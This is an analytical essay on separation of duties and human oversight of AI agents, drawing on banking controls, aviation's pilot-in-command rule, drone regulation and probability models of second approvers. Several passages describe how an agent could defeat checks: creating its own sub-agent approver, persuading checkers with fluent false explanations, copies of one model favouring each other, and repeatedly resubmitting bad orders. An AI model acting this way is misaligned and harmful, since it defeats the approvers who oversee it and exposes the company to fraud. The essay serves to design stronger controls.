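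Their system, ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), gives each of two administrators a separate copy of the machine, and each makes the required change there. ISE-T then compares the files they changed. If the results are equivalent, it applies the change to the real machine. Otherwise it shows both administrators the differences so they can resolve them.

Potter and colleagues asked nine experienced computer users to carry out eleven tasks, such as installing a program or changing the time of a scheduled job. They classed the results of eight tasks as equivalent, although individual users sometimes departed from the common solution. Two other tasks produced unwanted mismatches. In one, users installed a remote login service, which creates a new random encryption key each time. In the other, users edited a configuration file in slightly different ways, and some added a comment.

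For the last task, each user created a backdoor, a hidden way to regain full control of the machine. No two backdoors matched, so ISE-T detected all of them. This was an easy test, since the users had not coordinated. Two administrators who conspired could agree on the same backdoor and get ISE-T to accept it. The study didn't measure how often two honest administrators make the same mistake, which ISE-T would also accept.

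Duplication has a big advantage over approval because a tired checker can approve a change without reading it, whereas in ISE-T no change takes effect until the second administrator has done the work. But this doubles the labour, which Potter and colleagues accept is too expensive for many companies. They offer a cheaper version that applies one administrator's change immediately and logs it for a later audit, but a dishonest administrator could use the delay to hide a backdoor.

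AI reduces the cost of duplication, because a second agent can repeat a task for little money. Duplication works best when a task has one correct result. Two agents that independently read an invoice should arrive at the same amount and account number. But if two agents each write a program, the text will almost never match, even if both programs are good, so somebody would need a way to compare what the programs do.

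### When checkers stop checking

A formal separation of duties can remain in place after people stop doing the checks it requires. Engdahl (2014), in *Ensuring regulatory compliance in banking and finance through effective controls*, studied cases of this in the Swedish financial sector. Gullibility, loyalty and dependence on colleagues led checkers to neglect their duty to review and approve other people's work. They could still carry on with their own tasks, so nothing in their daily work pushed them to resume checking. Engdahl argues that the breakdowns even encouraged crime.

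According to Engdahl, an effective control requires checkers who are relatively autonomous and depend on third parties, and it requires the maker's and checker's tasks to depend on each other. For example, an accountant who cannot close the day's books without the bank's confirmation has a practical reason to seek it. ISE-T creates a similar dependence, since neither administrator can finish the job alone.

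Engdahl used these cases to show how controls break down, so they are not evidence of how often that happens. They do suggest that hiring honest people is not enough, because loyal and trusting employees may be the least likely to question a colleague. Credit checks are a common method of screening, but in 2010 an official of the credit-reporting company TransUnion told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a correlation between a person's credit report and their likelihood of committing fraud.

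An AI checker has no friendship with the maker, but like a human checker, it will approve a bad payment if it accepts the maker's explanation as evidence and the explanation is good enough.

### Two agents with one owner

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the dealer and the back-office manager with AI agents. One agent prepares payments and the other approves them. They have separate accounts, so the payment software treats this as dual control. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly allowed different programs to hold the two keys. It is harder to tell whether a single accident, deception or breach of trust could defeat both agents.

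In many companies, a single fault or person could compromise both agents. If both run on the same AI model, the same flaw may cause both to misread an invoice. If both rely on the same email inbox, one forged message can deceive them. If one administrator controls both, that person can rewrite both sets of instructions. The second agent may still catch some of the first one's mistakes, so it is worth having as an automated test. But it should not count as the second party to a reserved decision. That role should go to a person or an outside organisation.

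Government guidance on agents is similarly cautious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with international partners, covers the risks from agents' privileges and unclear accountability. In its summary of the guidance, the Centre advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, with strict control of privileges, strong identity management and human oversight. Letting two agents release a €5 million payment by themselves would be hard to reconcile with this advice.

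The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that some AI agents can create sub-agents to do parts of a task. A maker that could create its own checker could approve its own payments, like a bank employee who sets up a login for a fictitious colleague. The payment system should therefore accept approvals only from identities that the maker can neither create nor control.

*Whole of AI lifecycle*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, allows AI agents to carry out responsibilities but requires government agencies to assign accountability for the resulting decisions to a human. The Digital Transformation Agency also wants developers to build constraints into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass approvals. Developers could follow the Clark-Wilson model and treat the agent like the storekeeper, who can act only through a certified program that refuses any payment without a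 valid approval. This is safer than relying on an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the agent may misunderstand the instruction or an attacker may talk the agent out of following it.

Certifying the agent itself would be much harder. Clark and Wilson's certified programs carry out well-defined transactions, whereas an agent can respond differently to two similar requests. De Koning's worry about constantly changing software also applies, since a company may replace the underlying model several times a year and would have to recertify the agent each time.

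Singapore's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), addressed agents in finance more directly in July 2026, when it published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a framework it developed with banks and technology companies. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework covers agents that initiate payments or approve credit applications. It sets out how institutions can authorise an agent's action, trigger human review and record the decision before the action goes ahead. The framework is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS expects. MAS has been preparing separate guidelines on AI risk management, which will also cover agents.

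Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) explains that the framework assumes agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice. People would then review only the actions that meet some trigger, such as a payment above a certain amount or to a new account. Whoever sets the trigger decides which payments a person reviews. If the team that runs the agent can also change the trigger, it can remove the human check without breaking any rule, so under separation of duties, a bank would give that power to someone else.

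## The pilot in command's final authority

Banks and missile forces divide dangerous actions between people, but aviation law leaves the decision to one person, the pilot in command, because a crew in an emergency may not have time to settle a disagreement.

### What the rule allows

The US version, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft's operation and direct responsibility for it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the rules, but only those "of this part", meaning the general operating rules in Part 91. The pilot must report the deviation in writing if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks.

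The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the aviation standards that countries work from. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), which is Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command." The European Commission copied this sentence word for word into *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012).

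ICAO holds the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain who hands over to the first officer or the autopilot remains responsible for the flight. The captain may depart from the rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". This standard is stricter than the American one, but it doesn't require an emergency to already be under way.

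ICAO also requires the pilot to study the weather, the fuel needed and an alternative plan before any flight that leaves the area around the airport. A company that gives an employee the last word over an AI agent could likewise require the employee to study the task and choose a fallback before the agent starts.

### From ship's master to airline captain

In a column for AIN, a business aviation publication, the pilot and safety consultant Kipp Lau traces the captain's authority to maritime law. A ship at sea needed a single commander responsible for the vessel, its cargo and its crew. Aircraft had little need for one until flying boats such as Pan Am's Clippers began carrying several crew members. The American rule has hardly changed since the 1930s. The US pilots' association AOPA draws the same comparison in *Who's the Boss*.

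The comparison is imperfect because a sailing ship's master could be out of contact for weeks. An airline captain can usually reach controllers and the company by radio, but is short of time. Lau notes that an aircraft on the ground has "zero airspeed", which leaves time to consult others, and that US airline rules limit the captain's full authority to the flight itself.

The authority has other limits. In *Pilot In Command*, a lawyer's guide to § 91.3, Reigel (2005) explains that the pilot must still follow the regulations outside an emergency. The emergency must also be one that the pilot did not cause and could not have avoided through sound judgement. The text of § 91.3 does not include this condition, which matters because many emergencies begin with an earlier mistake, such as taking off with too little fuel. A pilot in that position should still do whatever saves the aircraft, but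 may face a penalty for breaking rules to do so.

Pilots decide on the spot whether an emergency exists, and they don't always have to tell air traffic control. Investigators and courts decide later whether the response was reasonable. Reigel concedes that they don't always consider the whole situation the pilot faced.

### Two signatures before departure

US airlines use a two-person rule on the ground. A dispatcher, who works in the airline's operations centre, plans the flight with the captain and follows its progress. An FAA document in the Federal Register describes the two as jointly responsible. Airlines must have dispatchers for scheduled flights, while charter flights follow different release rules. Under section 121.663 of the federal regulations, the captain and the dispatcher may sign the flight release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can stop it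 by refusing to sign.

The dispatcher is not in the cockpit and does not share the captain's wish to depart. But both work for the same airline and usually read the same weather forecast, so commercial pressure or an inaccurate forecast could mislead both.

The captain has much more authority after departure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives an airline captain full control over the other crew members in flight, "without limitation", even if the captain isn't certified to do their jobs. The nuclear two-person rule, by contrast, requires each member of the team to be able to spot the other's mistakes. However, under section 121.627, a captain may not continue towards an airport if the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot be completed safely, unless the captain believes there is no safer course.

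Companies could divide authority over AI agents in the same way. Two people would approve a long task before it starts, when a delay does little harm, and one named person would have the power to redirect or stop the agent while it runs.

### A captain who has to listen

Final authority does little good if the captain misses something the rest of the crew knows. On Tenerife in March 1977, a KLM captain began to take off in fog while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear. The captain insisted that it was, and nobody challenged him again. The collision killed 583 people.

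In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the falling fuel level but did not press the point. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, then recommended participative management training for captains and assertiveness training for the rest of the cockpit crew. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a full training programme in 1981. The approach became known as crew resource management.

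Crew resource management training teaches captains to brief the crew, explain what they intend to do and ask whether anyone has doubts. Other crew members learn to state a concern, propose an action and repeat it more firmly if the captain doesn't respond. At many airlines, if the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges, the other pilot assumes incapacitation and takes control.

None of this removed the captain's final authority. First officers now have a duty to raise objections, which captains must listen to but may still overrule. Some pilots mocked the early courses as "charm school". In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. They found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and often behaved differently afterwards, but could not establish that it had made flying safer.

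The FAA also treats command as a skill that people have to learn. In 2020 it adopted a 2016 proposal, summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, to train all airline captains in leadership and command.

Crew resource management was a response to crew members staying silent about problems. A first officer who risks embarrassment to raise an objection probably means it, so the objection is itself some evidence of a problem. An AI adviser does not face that risk, and it can easily produce a fluent argument for almost any course of action. A person with final authority over an AI system therefore needs to practice a different skill, looking for evidence that does not come from the adviser.

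### Limits that the pilot cannot exceed

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Airbus and Boeing have disagreed about whether software should stop a pilot from flying outside the envelope.

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, normally has hard limits. Its computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also prevent it from pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) with its flaps up, and from raising its nose so far that the wings stall. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. When the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling.

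Hard limits are most useful to a pilot under extreme stress. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. Advocates of soft limits reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit. The manoeuvre badly damaged the aircraft, but the crew landed it in San Francisco. With a hard limit on g, they might not have pulled out in time. But the example is weaker support for soft limits than it seems, because a hard limit on bank would probably have kept the aircraft out of the dive.

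Both sides can also cite US Airways Flight 1549, the A320 that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009. The NTSB found that the protections let the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, pull the stick fully back without the risk of a stall. Sullenberger has argued that the same software held the nose lower than he wanted just before touchdown and made the impact harder.

Hard limits are also only as reliable as their sensors. In 2008 the computers of a Qantas A330 acted on false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. They pushed the nose down twice, injuring 119 people, and at first the captain's stick had no effect. False readings of the same kind contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

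The pilot of an Airbus still has final legal authority, but in practice the designers decided years earlier that nobody may do certain things with the aircraft. Such limits make sense for actions that are almost never right, as long as designers can define those actions precisely and measure them reliably.

Hard limits are easier to justify for an AI agent, which has no claim to final authority. For example, a payment system could refuse any transfer above $10,000 that an agent requests, whatever reasons the agent gives. The company would still have to decide who can lift the limit, and the agent should not be able to lift it itself.

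### Blame without control

ICAO's rules keep the pilot responsible for avoiding a collision even when onboard equipment advises which way to go. A pilot may have to choose between the equipment and a controller who gives the opposite instruction, as happened before the Überlingen collision in 2002. As machines do more of the flying, pilots may be left responsible for more than they can control.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

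One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the A330's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the hard limits that prevent a stall stopped working. The surprised pilots then stalled the aircraft. Elish objects that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

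Lawsuits can reinforce the pattern. Reigel writes that the first "finger-pointing" after an accident is at the pilot. The injured may also sue the aircraft's owner or the company that operated it, but the underlying issue is usually whether the pilot failed to exercise authority properly. Elish's cases cannot show how common misplaced blame is, but the idea has some experimental support. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when the two shared control and both made mistakes.

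The best reply to Elish is that personal responsibility gives captains a reason to use their authority. A captain who expects to answer for a crash has a strong reason to refuse a badly maintained aircraft, even if the airline wants it to leave. If a manufacturer, an airline and a software supplier share the blame, perhaps nobody will have enough reason to refuse. The pilots of Flight 447 also had some control, since the aircraft could still fly and lowering the nose early enough would have ended the stall.

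This reply works when the responsible person has enough time and information to change the outcome. It supports holding captains responsible for the decision to take off, but not blaming someone who had two seconds to correct software they could not inspect. Investigators could apply the same test to a person who approves an AI agent's actions by asking what a competent person could have done with the same screen and the same amount of time.

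### One pilot in the cruise

European regulators have been studying whether a second pilot is needed throughout a flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls of all jet airliners. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied between 2019 and 2022 for approval of extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot rests outside the cockpit during the cruise while the other flies alone.

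For EASA, researchers combined literature reviews, interviews and a large survey with two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main difficulties were these:

- **Incapacitation.** In one simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The researchers found no device that was as reliable.
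- **Waking up.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, so the resting pilot may be of little use in a sudden emergency.
- **Cross-checking.** The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's check on the first. In one experiment a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a medical diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

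Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, although the experiment had few participants. But crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest, which probably weakens crew resource management when it is most needed. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all their planned systems, so the report does not prove that flying with one pilot in the cruise could never be safe enough.

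The resting pilot may be the pilot in command. Under the trial procedure, a pilot who had just woken took no part in decisions for a fixed recovery period, but several participants thought it unrealistic to expect this of a captain in an emergency. Captains already sleep on long flights with extra pilots, but two other people stay in the cockpit. With a crew of two, the person with final authority would be asleep while the other pilot worked with nobody to check them.

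EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It made manufacturers prove new cockpit technology in two-pilot operations first. Companies could apply this to AI by running an automated checker alongside the human one and comparing what each catches before they remove the human.

In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on every flight deck, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions' members have jobs at stake, but the EASA study supports the unions' point about cross-checking.

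In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA acted because of safety concerns and widespread noncompliance in training and operations, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citations*. The noncompliance matters because an exemption that depends on extra training gives little protection if operators skip the training.

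### When the machine lands the aircraft

Some small aircraft can already land without a pilot in an emergency. The FAA first certified Garmin's Autoland system in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start by itself when it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, runway length and fuel. It then announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

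Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency in December 2025, in Colorado. A King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure, and the system engaged automatically. According to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control while they monitored it. They could have switched it off, so leaving it on was a use of their final authority.

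The classic rule works poorly when the pilot is unconscious, because the person whom § 91.3 makes responsible cannot decide anything, and the passenger who turns on automatic control may know nothing about flying. Automatic control is still easy to defend, because the alternative is almost certainly a crash, and a pilot who recovers can take over again. It is much harder to defend an AI system that takes control because a human is slow or disagrees with it.

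Airbus has tested emergency diversion and automatic landing for airliners in a project called DragonFly. But Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that a lack of regulatory support may keep it at the research stage for years.

### Drones without a pilot in command

The FAA has proposed a more radical change for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Its draft rule, Part 108, would cover commercial uses such as package delivery and surveying by drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds and fly no higher than 400 feet (Holland & Knight, 2025). The FAA reasons that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025).

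Part 108 would make the operating company, rather than an individual pilot, primarily responsible. Commercial UAV News explains that the company would have to ensure that everyone involved in a flight is qualified. It would also need an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator, both new roles. AirData, a drone software company, describes the supervisor as the final authority on safe operation of all the company's drones. The coordinator would watch flights in real time, possibly of several drones at once, and intervene when necessary. According to Pilot Institute, a training company, the FAA would not certify either of them, and simplified controls would limit what the coordinator could do.

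Under the classic rule, one person is responsible for a flight, has final authority over it and can usually take the controls. Part 108 would make a company responsible and give final authority to a supervisor who may not be watching the flight. The coordinator would monitor it but have only limited means to intervene.

The drone industry is divided. DroneUp, a delivery company, opposes removing the remote pilot because it thinks the new roles fall short of established standards for aviators. An article on DroneXL (2025) proposes keeping most of Part 108 but adding a category of low-risk flights, flown by hand or on simple programmed routes, for which a certified remote pilot would be responsible.

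Pilots of ordinary aircraft object that they would sometimes have to give way to drones if their own aircraft did not broadcast its position. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and for busy airspace. AOPA wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

The Part 108 rule is not yet final. The FAA missed its 7 December 2026 deadline, and the draft had been under White House review since July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

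Making the company responsible is reasonable because it chooses the software and decides how many drones each coordinator must watch. It also partly addresses Elish's concern, since blaming a coordinator with limited controls would be unfair. But the company earns money from every flight, and it doesn't need anyone whose own licence is at risk to agree that a particular flight is safe. The FAA could reduce this problem by letting any coordinator ground a drone without the supervisor's permission and by forbidding companies to punish coordinators who do so in good faith.

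## What simple models predict about a second approver

A pilot in command may have to decide alone because the crew has no time to agree. When there is time, adding a second approver looks like an obvious improvement, and basic probability gives a first estimate of how much it helps.

Suppose an AI agent at the manufacturer prepares payment orders and an employee checks each one. The employee approves 10% of the bad orders and 95% of the good ones. The company is considering adding a second, equally accurate checker. These percentages are illustrative, but the formulas work for any values.

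### Both must approve, or either may

Suppose a company has two people check each order, and each of them misses 10% of bad orders and accepts 95% of good ones. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad orders get through, and so do 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of good ones. Compared with a single checker, the company lets through a tenth as many bad orders and wrongly refuses about twice as many good ones.

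Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines the errors of its members, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one unit can approve it. If two evaluators each independently approve a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².

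| Arrangement | Good orders approved | Bad orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 95% | 10% |
| Both must approve (hierarchy) | 90.25% | 1% |
| Either may approve (polyarchy) | 99.75% | 19% |

Two-person control is a hierarchy in this sense. A polyarchy is better when wrongly refusing is worse than wrongly approving, as with an emergency stop. A company might require two people to approve a payment before an agent releases it, but let either of them shut the agent down.

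The second checker's value depends on how common and costly bad orders are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 orders are bad. The second checker stops nine more of them and wrongly refuses about 470 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if stopping a bad order saves at least 52 times as much as wrongly refusing a good one costs. Stopping a $400,000 fraud easily justifies 52 one-hour delays, but stopping a bad order for office chairs may not.

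The calculation leaves out the checkers' wages. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes the cost of evaluation and works out the best number of evaluators and, for committees, the best level of consensus. The formulas also treat a refusal as final, although the treasurer can usually correct a refused payment and resubmit it.

### When one cause misleads both checkers

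The figure of 1% relies on independence, which often fails, for example when both checkers read the same forged email.

Reliability engineers handle such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. Let *q* be each checker's miss rate and *b* the share of those misses that come from a cause that also defeats the other checker. The joint miss rate is then approximately

*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)².

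The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate mistakes that happen to coincide. With *q* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, the terms are 3% and 0.5%, so both checkers miss about 3.5% of bad orders. The second checker still stops almost two thirds of what the first one misses, but three and a half times as many bad orders get through as the independent calculation gives.

Adding more checkers with the same weakness barely helps. A third reduces the joint miss rate to 3.03%, and no number of them can bring it below 3%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this model to AI systems that audit other AI systems, and concludes that one auditor that shares no components with the audited system can be better than an unlimited number that share some. In the payment example, one extra checker without the shared weakness lowers the joint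 miss rate to 1%, while a hundred with it leave the rate at 3%.

The beta-factor model assumes that checkers with no shared cause fail independently, but some cases are hard for every checker. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes a similar problem with people, who tend to rely on similar information or process it in similar ways even when they decide separately.

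A second checker can help much less when both checkers find the same orders hard to catch. Suppose 90% of bad orders are crude and each checker misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are skilful forgeries and each checker misses 82%. Each checker then misses 10% of bad orders overall. Even if the two never influence each other, both miss 6.8% of bad orders, mostly the skilful ones. A company therefore can't work out the joint miss rate from individual scores. It has to give both checkers the same planted bad orders and count how often both approve.

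Shared errors are also hard to notice in daily work. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) that a user cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one. They cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent. If 1% of orders are bad, a treasurer who makes this mistake would think that about one in 8,900 orders with two approvals is bad. With *b* = 0.3, the true figure is about one in 2,600.

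### When each checker relies on the other

Both calculations assume that the checkers work as hard in a pair as they would alone. Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task, could undo the benefit. Experiments have measured how much people loaf, and the model gives the amount of loafing that would make the second checker useless.

If a lone checker has a miss rate of 10%, adding a second could make both relax and miss more. When their errors are independent, two checkers are safer than one only if the square of their new miss rate is below 10%, so each checker's miss rate must stay below the square root of 0.1, or about 32%. The margin is smaller when errors have shared causes. If *b* stays at 0.3, the break-even miss rate is only 24%.

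Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when rational people would relax this much. In the model, everyone on a team is punished if an error gets past all of them, and each person chooses how much effort to put into catching errors. As the team grows, one person's vigilance is less likely to matter, so each person's miss rate rises.

Whether a second checker lowers the team's miss rate depends on how much more effort it takes to miss less. Suppose each halving of a checker's miss rate takes the same extra effort. A checker who would choose a miss rate of 10% when working alone would choose about 32% as one of a pair. The joint miss rate would stay at 10%, so the company would pay a second salary without catching more errors. The pair does better than one checker if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and worse if it takes less.

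Cheng's result depends on collective punishment. If the company plants bad orders and rewards each checker for the ones they personally catch, a colleague's presence no longer reduces the benefit of paying attention.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made a broader argument about nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US nuclear sites added guards, and experts told Congress they should add more. Sagan warned that extra guards could reduce security in three ways:

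- **Common-mode error.** An extra component can bring in a failure that defeats the whole system. For example, a new guard may be working for the attackers.
- **Social shirking.** Guards may do less because they expect colleagues to act.
- **Overcompensation.** An organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

The payment example illustrates overcompensation. When *b* = 0.3, adding a second checker lowers the miss rate from 10% to 3.5%. If the company then lets the agent prepare three times as many payments, slightly more bad ones will get through than with one checker.

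The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn accepted that guards affect each other's performance but questioned Sagan's numbers. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) explains that Sagan's shirking model gives a lone guard 75% effectiveness and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard for each one added, so that with six guards, nobody does anything. Even under this harsh assumption, a second guard raises the chance that at least one guard succeeds from 75% to 84%. A third lowers it slightly.

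Bunn prefers to multiply each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The team's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, the team's effectiveness rises to almost 100%. Bunn's criticism is persuasive because neither he nor the researcher he criticizes had data on how strongly guards shirk. He suggested collecting such data from mock attacks, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

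Later computer simulations in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) partly supported Sagan. Common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the problem worse, but overcompensation alone did not have this effect. The simulations show what follows from Sagan's hypotheses but don't test whether real guards behave this way.

The comparison with guards is also limited because a traitor with a gun can attack the other guards, whereas a corrupt approver can only approve bad orders or refuse good ones. If the other checker works as hard as before, adding a corrupt second approver does not increase the company's risk of making bad payments.

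### When the checker sides with the maker

Bribery gives a checker a reason to approve a fraud, which laziness alone does not. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that he published in revised form in 1986. He describes a factory in which a worker makes parts, a supervisor tests a sample for faults and the owner sees only the supervisor's report.

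If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the supervisor, a fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. The owner can then pay the worker according to the supervisor's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two can hide faults and share the worker's bonus. In this example, the owner is then better off without a supervisor.

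Tirole thought that supervisors can be useful. If the owner can observe something else related to quality, the owner can make the supervisor's pay depend on it. For payments, the reconciler's comparison with the bank's records can provide this information.

The secret rewards are usually favours rather than cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of the French state tobacco monopoly, which found that foremen usually sided with their workers. Long relationships make such favours easier to return, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. NIST's advice to rotate the people who give approvals follows the same logic, but a new checker knows less about the suppliers.

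Collusion can be cheap compared with the amounts at stake. Suppose a maker wants to steal $400,000, and the checker would lose $500,000 in future earnings if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, the checker's expected loss is $50,000, so the maker can offer twice that and still keep $300,000. The whole $400,000 would be too small a bribe only if the chance of being caught exceeded 80%. The calculation leaves out conscience and fear of prison, which stop many people from taking bribes.

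In Tirole's model, the supervisor sees the evidence and then lies about it. Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) added a second kind of bargain, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. They found that the owner can ignore this second kind if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information.

If both the maker and the checker are AI systems, the company can erase the checker's memory after each review, which breaks up their relationship more thoroughly than rotating staff would. But this doesn't help if two copies of one model favour each other's work even without any shared history.

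### A persuasive proposer

An agent that writes the case for its own proposals can raise *q* and *b* together, because a convincing false explanation makes each checker more likely to approve a bad order, and both checkers read the same explanation. Experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people, and even a moderate effect could matter a lot here.

Suppose the explanation raises each checker's miss rate from 10% to 20%. If *b* stays at 0.3, the joint miss rate rises from 3.5% to 8%. If the shared explanation also raises *b* to 0.5, the joint miss rate is 11%, so the company's two checkers let through more bad orders than one checker did when the agent was less persuasive.

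If the agent's developer trains it to get orders approved, training will favour explanations that checkers accept, including some that are wrong, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

The second checker should work from different evidence. The company could hide the agent's explanation from that person and instead provide the signed contract and a phone number from the company's own files. If this returns the second checker's miss rate to 10% and removes the shared causes of misses, the joint miss rate falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, even though the agent's explanation keeps the first checker's miss rate at 20%.

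Using a single *b* for all proposals probably makes the formula understate the danger, because an agent that can try many arguments may find ones that work on both checkers.

### Speed and repeated attempts

A low miss rate gives less protection against an agent that can try many times. If two checkers jointly miss 1% of bad orders, the chance that they stop all of 100 independent bad orders is 0.99 to the 100th power, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one gets through. With a joint miss rate of 3.5%, that chance rises to 97%.

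What the company does after a refusal can matter more than the miss rate. If it suspends the agent as soon as a checker catches a bad order, the agent succeeds only if its first bad order gets through, so its chance of success falls from 63% to 1%. An agent that may revise and resubmit after each refusal gets all 100 attempts.

This remedy works only if the checkers can tell an attack from a false alarm. Suppose the agent submits 600 orders an hour and 1% are bad. The two checkers will refuse about six bad orders and about 58 good ones, so about ten of every eleven refusals are mistakes. The company cannot suspend the agent 64 times an hour. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a similar problem at MagicSchool, an education company that uses AI models to check its products. Real failures had become so rare that a false-alarm rate of only 1% overwhelmed its human analysts.

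Staffing is an even bigger obstacle. If each review takes two minutes and every order needs two reviews, 600 orders an hour would require 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, of work every hour. The company would need 40 people working without breaks. Having the second checker skip orders that the first had refused would save only about an hour of this work, because the first approves most orders.

With four checkers instead of 40, the company can properly review 60 orders an hour, and the queue grows by 540 every hour. To keep up, the checkers would have to spend only 12 seconds on each review, and at that speed the 10% miss rate is no longer believable.

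The company could instead send only the riskiest tenth of the orders to its four checkers. If this selection includes 90% of the bad orders and each pair of checkers misses 3.5% of those, about 13% of all bad orders get through, most of them without any review. The same staff could review the riskiest fifth with one person per order. If that selection included 97% of the bad orders, slightly fewer would get through, even with a miss rate of 10%. Improving the selection can therefore stop as many bad orders as adding a second approver.

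These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but if an agent submits 100 near-copies of one bad order, the checkers may catch all of them or none. The calculations also assume a constant miss rate, although tired checkers probably miss more.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Using AI models as checkers would solve the staffing problem, but then *b* depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

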